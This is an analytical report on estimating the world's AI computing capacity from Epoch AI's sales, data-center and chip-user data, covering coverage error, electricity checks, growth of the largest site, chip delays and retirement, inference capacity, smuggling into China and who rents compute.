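| Number of similar sites | Independent errors only | With a shared error of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 17% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 15.0% |

Studying ten times as many sites would increase coverage but barely improve the accuracy of a total that already includes 100 sites. A better measurement of how much power a TPU server needs would improve accuracy more.

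Some of Epoch AI's revisions seem to correct errors shared across sites. In June 2026, its table listed 65,000 H100e for the first two buildings at Google's Omaha site and 80,000 for Google's Papillion site. The newer records list 88,000 and 101,000. Both estimates rose by a similar proportion, as they would if Epoch AI had changed an assumption about Google's chips.

If independent site errors were the only source of uncertainty, the 90% interval around the 46% coverage estimate would be about 43–49%. The actual interval is 30–79%, which corresponds to a standard error of almost 30%, about as much as for a single site. Nearly all of this uncertainty must come from assumptions shared across sites and from uncertainty about world sales.

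### How the databases depend on each other

Epoch AI's databases feed into each other in this order:

chip sales → chip owners → chip types at each site → compute at each site

Coverage compares the compute recorded at individual sites with the world total. If the sales data overstated the performance of Google's chips by 20%, the world total for those chips would be 20% too high, and so would the compute of every site where Epoch AI had inferred the chips from that data. The ratio between the two would stay the same, so the error would not show up in the coverage estimate.

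Epoch AI also takes its figures for xAI's chips, and some of its figures for Amazon's, from its own site studies. It leaves those figures out when it infers a site's chips, to avoid confirming its own assumptions.

That rule prevents the worst kind of circularity, but site estimates for Google's and Microsoft's buildings still depend on sales data unless someone has disclosed the chips inside.

A sales total that comes from site records can also distort estimates of coverage. Epoch AI's first estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips would have put 40% of them at New Carlisle and Canton, instead of about 74%.

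To estimate coverage without sales data, an analyst would need a second, independently compiled list of data centers. If that list had 200 AI sites and 60 of them were also in Epoch AI's database, the database's estimated coverage would be 30% of AI sites. However, both lists would tend to include the largest and most publicized sites, so the overlap would overstate coverage. SemiAnalysis has a long enough list for this comparison, but it is private.

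### A check against electricity use

Electricity data could provide a more independent test. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which compiles energy statistics for governments, estimates how much electricity data centers use each year, including those focused on AI. Its figures are in terawatt-hours (TWh), a unit of energy, so they need converting before they can be compared with chips:

average power = annual energy ÷ 8,760 hours

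average facility power capacity = average power ÷ average load

A site's load is the average share of its capacity that it draws. Idle time and maintenance keep the load below 100%, and Epoch AI gives 60–80% for the sites in its database.

The sales data also provide an estimate of annual electricity use. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the chips it had counted, over 15 million H100e, would draw more than 10 GW before any overheads. It multiplies chip power by 2.5 to get facility power, which gives about 25 GW. If facility power doubled during 2025 to 25 GW, it averaged about 18 GW. At a load of 60–80%, AI data centers would have used **95–126 TWh** that year.

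An outside figure of 40 TWh or 300 TWh would be strong evidence against the sales-based total. A figure near 100 TWh would support it only loosely, as the reverse calculation shows. That calculation again assumes that capacity doubled during the year. It uses the power needs of H100s in the low case and GB200-type chips in the high case, with a peak PUE of 1.4 for both.

| Step | Low case | High case |
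|---|---|---|
| Annual energy | 100 TWh | 100 TWh |
| Average power | 11.4 GW | 11.4 GW |
| Average load | 80% | 60% |
| Average capacity over the year | 14.3 GW | 19.0 GW |
| Capacity at the end of the year | 19.8 GW | 26.4 GW |
| H100e per MW of facility power | 490 | 860 |
| Compute at the end of the year | 9.7 million H100e | 22.7 million H100e |

The sales data imply that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, near the middle of this range. But 100 TWh would also be consistent with a total 40% lower or higher, so electricity figures could reveal an error of a factor of two or three, but not one of 20%.

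The comparison also depends on how an agency produces its figure. A figure based on shipments of AI servers has much the same weaknesses as Epoch AI's sales data. Meter readings would be better evidence, but AI-focused data centers may also contain ordinary servers, and ordinary cloud data centers may contain AI chips.

Estimates of AI power capacity can differ widely. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports that EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, and Epoch AI put AI power capacity in the United States at around 5 GW. If the United States had 75% of the world's capacity, as in the cluster list, the world total would have been 6.7 GW. The US estimate is older than the 25 GW estimate derived from sales, but capacity would have had to grow almost fourfold for both to be right. Epoch AI helped produce both estimates, so neither is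 an independent check on the other.

The site records can be checked against electricity statistics, without sales data. The 99 sites have 20.4 GW of facility power, so at a load of 60–80% they would use 107–143 TWh in a full year. If official statistics for 2027 showed that all the world's AI data centers used less than 107 TWh, either Epoch AI's power estimates would be too high or the sites would be much less busy than it assumes.

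### Growth of the largest site

The largest data center is easier to track than the world's total compute because it requires finding only one site at a time. Epoch AI believes its database includes most of the data centers that have been the world's largest since 2024, even though it misses half of the world's compute.

Epoch AI fitted a line to ten successive records for compute at the largest site, from 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. On that trend, compute grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a factor of 2.3 a year. Power grew more slowly because newer chips do more computation per watt.

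World capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year before November 2026, more slowly than recorded compute but faster than recorded power. At that rate, a world total of 42 million H100e would reach 109 million after a year. Growth by a factor of 3.3 would bring it to 139 million, over a quarter more.

The growth rate of the largest site is uncertain. Epoch AI expects 80% of its compute estimates for the record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and 80% of their opening dates to be accurate to within three months. It ran 1,000 simulations with random errors of about that size, and 90% of them gave a growth rate between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. That range includes the growth rate of the world total, so we can't conclude from the data that the largest site is growing faster than the total.

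A bigger problem is that the record for the largest site's capacity rises in jumps. By the dates in Epoch AI's table, New Carlisle raised it from 490,000 to 690,000 H100e on 23 March 2026, an increase of 40% in one day. This raised the largest site's share of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 from 2.4% to 3.4%. World capacity can't jump like that, because it is the sum of deliveries to many owners.

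The record can also stay flat while the world total grows. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 has since grown to about 1.5 million H100e, more than the 1.1 million that Epoch AI projected for July. If the forecast is right, the record would still barely change for months while companies continued to fill hundreds of smaller buildings. Epoch AI then expects Goodnight to set a record of 2.0 million H100e in October 2027, and a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million about six weeks later, in November. The second would raise the record by 75% without a comparable increase in the world total.

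## Chips that are waiting, retired, smuggled or used by someone else

Sellers had delivered about 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026, but fewer were running. Some of the newest chips still lacked a rack or power, and some of the oldest had failed or been scrapped. Of the running chips, some were in countries not shown in their sales records, and many were used by companies that didn't own them.

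### Chips waiting for a building

Epoch AI assumes that chips start running one quarter after their sale. This matters a lot when sales grow quickly, because the newest quarter is a large share of all chips ever sold. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives a growth rate of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, quarterly sales would have risen from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to about 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million in the next three quarters.

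| Average delay | Running at the end of September 2026 (H100e) | Waiting (H100e) | Share waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 million | 0 | 0% |
| One quarter | 33 million | 9 million | 21% |
| Two quarters | 26 million | 16 million | 38% |
| Three quarters | 20 million | 22 million | 52% |

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it was short of buildings with power, but he didn't say how many. A backlog at one company need not change the average wait much. If Microsoft had bought 15% of the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026, and those chips had waited two quarters instead of one, about 1.1 million fewer H100e would have been running at the end of September, or 3% of the 33 million. The one-quarter assumption would be badly wrong only if several large buyers had similar backlogs.

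A data center building can start running much more than three months after its structure is finished. According to Epoch AI's record, Building 4 at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers. The analysts did not count it as running until May 2026, almost 15 months later. Applying the three months they allow for Building 2 would have put Building 4's opening a year too early, although the missing cooling towers were a sign that it might take longer.

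When a building is late, the owner can postpone delivery of the chips or install them elsewhere, so they don't always sit waiting. Neither Microsoft's backlog nor Huawei's building shows how long an average chip waits, so the one-quarter delay remains a guess. The larger risk is that this guess is too short, because the true delay can't be less than zero but could be much longer than three months.

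### Retirement

Rapid growth makes delay more important, but it makes retirement less important. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an NVIDIA data center chip at 3–6 years. If cumulative sales have grown at a steady rate, the share of all compute ever sold that is older than a given age is

share older than the age = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor)^(age in years)

| Annual growth of cumulative sales | Older than 3 years | Older than 5 years | Older than 6 years |
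|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6× | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1.5× | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 1.2× | 58% | 40% | 33% |

At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the world would lose less than 6% of its compute even if owners scrapped every chip at three years old.

Some chips also fail early. The lifespan can't be converted directly into a failure rate, because an owner may replace a chip that still works. But the effect of any assumed rate is easy to calculate. If a constant share of chips fails each year, the share of all compute still working is

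ln(growth) ÷ (ln(growth) − ln(1 − annual failure rate))

If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, an assumed failure rate of 5% a year leaves 95% of them working, and a rate of 10% leaves 90%. Even the higher rate would therefore matter less than three more months of delay.

Retirement affects estimates of electricity use more than estimates of compute. An A100 needs about 1,270 watts of chip power per H100e, and a GB200-type chip needs only 474. This gives an owner who is short of power a reason to retire working chips. Retiring 10,000 A100s removes 3,150 H100e but frees 4 MW of chip power, enough for about 3,300 GB200-type chips, or 8,400 H100e. Companies that can't get more power may therefore retire chips sooner than companies that can.

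### Running load

Epoch AI gives an average load of 60–80% for AI data centers. This figure helps to estimate their electricity use, but it is a poor measure of how much work the chips do. Analysts also shouldn't multiply deployed compute by it, because deployed compute includes chips that are briefly idle.

Suppose a site with 100 MW of capacity draws 70 MW on average. Its chips might run at full power for most of the day and stand nearly idle for the rest, or they might run all day at reduced power. Even hourly power readings would not show how much computation the chips did, because a chip still draws power while it waits for data from memory or repeats work lost in a crash.

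Two sites with the same chips and the same average load can do different amounts of computation. If the chips at one site perform 40% of their peak operations while working and the chips at the other perform 20%, the first site does twice as much arithmetic with a similar amount of electricity. Better software could close that gap without any change that satellite images or electricity meters would show.

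The AA-AgentPerf benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays real coding tasks and counts how many AI agents a system can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of measured power. This comes closer to measuring useful work, but the operator has to run the test on the machine, so outsiders can't use it to assess a data center.

### Peak performance and inference capacity

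The H100e has a similar limitation, because it measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) compares the two measures for all the AI chips sold so far, and finds that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while peak 8-bit performance grew 2.6-fold. A Russian trade-press article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and the 90% interval for the inference figure as 4.2 to 5.1. The estimate of 42 million H100e assumed that the year of 2.6-fold growth ended three months later, in September, but the sum of quarterly sales supports the estimate without that assumption.

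Li's calculation uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. In the modeled task, an AI agent already has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) of context in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. The chip must hold all that context and read it quickly, so memory capacity and bandwidth matter as well as arithmetic speed. The index also accounts for communication between chips and support for low-precision numbers.

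On this index, one GB300 equals eight H200s. Measured in H100e, it equals 2.53 H200s, because the H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as the H100. By mid-2026, the Blackwell generation made up 73% of the world's agentic inference capacity but 50% of its peak performance. Blackwell chips therefore provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per H100e as other chips.

The index is a model that doesn't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI tested it on Kimi K3, an open AI model, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. If the index overstates every chip by the same factor, the growth rate stays at 4.6. If it overstates only the B300 and GB300, which account for 47% of the capacity, by about a factor of two, the total for mid-2026 falls by almost a quarter. Growth would then be between 3.5 and 4.6, still well above 2.6.

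Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports an even bigger difference between generations, a 20-fold advantage for the GB300 over Hopper on AA-AgentPerf. That benchmark mainly measures performance per megawatt, while Epoch AI's index is per GPU, so the 20-fold and 8-fold figures may not be comparable. Both are far above the ratio of peak performance, which is good evidence that Blackwell has a real advantage in inference, but they are much less useful for estimating its size.

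Counting chips in H100e understated the growth of inference capacity as Blackwell arrived, but it may overstate that growth as Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, arrives. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the Rubin-generation VR200 should have about 2.2 times the inference capacity per GPU of the GB300, while Rubin's peak 8-bit performance is 3.5 times Blackwell's. Growth is already slowing by the index's measure. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold.

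A more basic objection is that an operation may not be the same amount of work on every chip. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a FuriosaAI chip built around a different mathematical operation from the matrix multiplication in GPUs, and argues that one of the chip's operations does more computation per unit of data. Such chips are too rare to affect a world total now, but the H100e would be a poor unit for them.

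### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has little effect on estimates of the world total, since the seller records the revenue wherever the chip ends up, but it does affect estimates of how much compute each country has. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. That is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. The figure combines two calculations:

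| Calculation | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion: chips leaving legitimate supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale: chips on the Chinese gray market | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e of chips were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduces this figure for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling. Without the reductions for weak evidence, dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million H100e, roughly twice Epoch AI's result.

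Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged compute. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. They explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages in the indictment imply that at least half of the total did. In the second, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 GPUs as about 111,000 H100e. The missing chips could also be waiting in a warehouse, and Epoch AI's range for how many of them reached China starts at zero.

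Epoch AI's resale calculation multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips per year. The midpoints are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, which gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 144,000. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had estimated 140,000 for the same year. This agreement is only weak support for Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI took most of this method and several of its ranges from the think tank.

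The combined interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two calculations, and acknowledges that this narrows the result. The low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either calculation and about equal to the total alleged by prosecutors and journalists, though many of those allegations remain unproven.

Customs statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that this pattern is consistent with smugglers moving over $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia. Smugglers have good reason to mislabel servers when they leave Malaysia, but less reason when they arrive in China, where selling the chips is legal.

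There are also innocent explanations for such a gap:

- China attributes imports to the country of origin. If a Malaysian factory sends servers to Singapore and a dealer there sells them to China, China may record a Malaysian import while Malaysia records an export to Singapore.
- The two customs services may classify the same machine differently. The main heading for computers, 8471, covers laptops as well as AI servers.
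- Import values normally include freight and insurance, and export values don't. This is too small to explain a sixfold difference.

Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. The trade gap is therefore better evidence that Malaysia's export records are incomplete than of how many AI chips crossed the border. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to compute, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100e, or a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. That figure may include chips from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, so adding it to the 282,000 could count some chips twice.

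Shipments into Malaysia are even weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier. But large data centers in Malaysia, including a site in Johor with 473 MW of IT power, could account for much of the increase.

Malaysia has required permits for all exports, trans-shipments and transits of high-performance US chips since July 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025). OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes a later shipment that fits the mislabeling theory: 72 servers that someone had declared as computer components and meant to re-export to another Asian country. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit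 that investigates illicit networks, also found a consistent pattern of chip movements in six months of government records. It thinks its count is almost certainly too low, because it included only chips explicitly named in the documents.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, or 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise China's share to 9%, and adding 1.6 million would raise it to 14%.

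### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Satellite images could in principle show where chips in China end up, whatever route they took. The Horinger campus is a useful test because Epoch AI, which withheld the names of Chinese systems in its older cluster list, has studied this campus building by building. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the campus had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a site owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) that was then the largest AI data center in the world.

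| Site | H100e | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 476 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1,175 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power, which accounts for a factor of about 5.6. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from its chips, which Epoch AI believes are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

The images worked well for following construction. Huawei began clearing land for three zones on the same day in October 2023, and the analysts later concluded from the cooling equipment that two zones were for AI and the third was not. They used the turning fans on Building 5 to date its opening to August 2026. That opening nearly doubled the campus total, from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e.

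The number of chips is much less certain. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. If Huawei's racks were full, the campus would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000, and its buildings would look the same from above. The projection for Building 6 has the same problem because it applies the 76% to a reported capacity of 100,000 chips, and it assumes that all of them will be Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT.

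Horinger therefore shows that analysts can find and date a large campus in China. It is much weaker evidence that they can count the chips inside, and one campus can't show how many others they have missed. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because so little information is available.

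### Who uses the chips

The location and owner of a chip still leave open who uses it. Epoch AI launched a separate database for this in September 2026 with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It covers five American developers and includes the compute they use for research, training and inference:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
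|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of the 20 million that sellers had delivered by then. If only 16 million were running, the share was 38%. Most of the world's AI compute was therefore used for other purposes, such as serving other cloud customers or running recommendation systems.

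OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own enormous numbers of chips, but the labs get only part of them. Google, for example, rents out many of its chips and uses others for its own products. Anyone who adds a list of chip owners to a list of chip users will count the same chips twice.

Developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI works from indirect evidence, mainly power and spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes models that combine many uncertain inputs, and admits that some of the ranges involve guesswork. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed its power capacity for three years:

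| End of year | Power (GW) | Estimated H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Even with the power known, the interval for 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, since the chip mix is uncertain.

Spending gives a rougher estimate of compute because long contracts, discounts and newer chips all change the price. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $2 per H100e-hour, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million H100e for the whole quarter. At $3 the figure would be 1.5 million, and at $1.50 about 3 million.

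Evidence about a building rarely narrows these ranges. New Carlisle has 818,000 H100e, and Epoch AI names it after both Anthropic and Amazon. If Amazon kept 30% of the site for itself or other customers, Anthropic would have 573,000. The fans, generators and substations would look the same whether or not Amazon kept a share, and the electricity bill would be the same if the other customers kept the chips equally busy. The division of capacity can also change without any construction. SpaceXAI built its data centers for its own models, but its parent company, SpaceX, now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google.

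SpaceXAI's narrow interval for 2025 depends on the company having used its own chips. As it takes on tenants, its own use will become harder to estimate, even if analysts know exactly which chips it owns.

Renting also means that the compute a country's companies use can differ from the compute located in that country. Current US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent AI chips in data centers abroad, with some restrictions, and Epoch AI leaves those chips out of its smuggling estimate. A Chinese developer might therefore train a model on legally exported chips in Malaysia that aren't counted in any estimate of China's compute.
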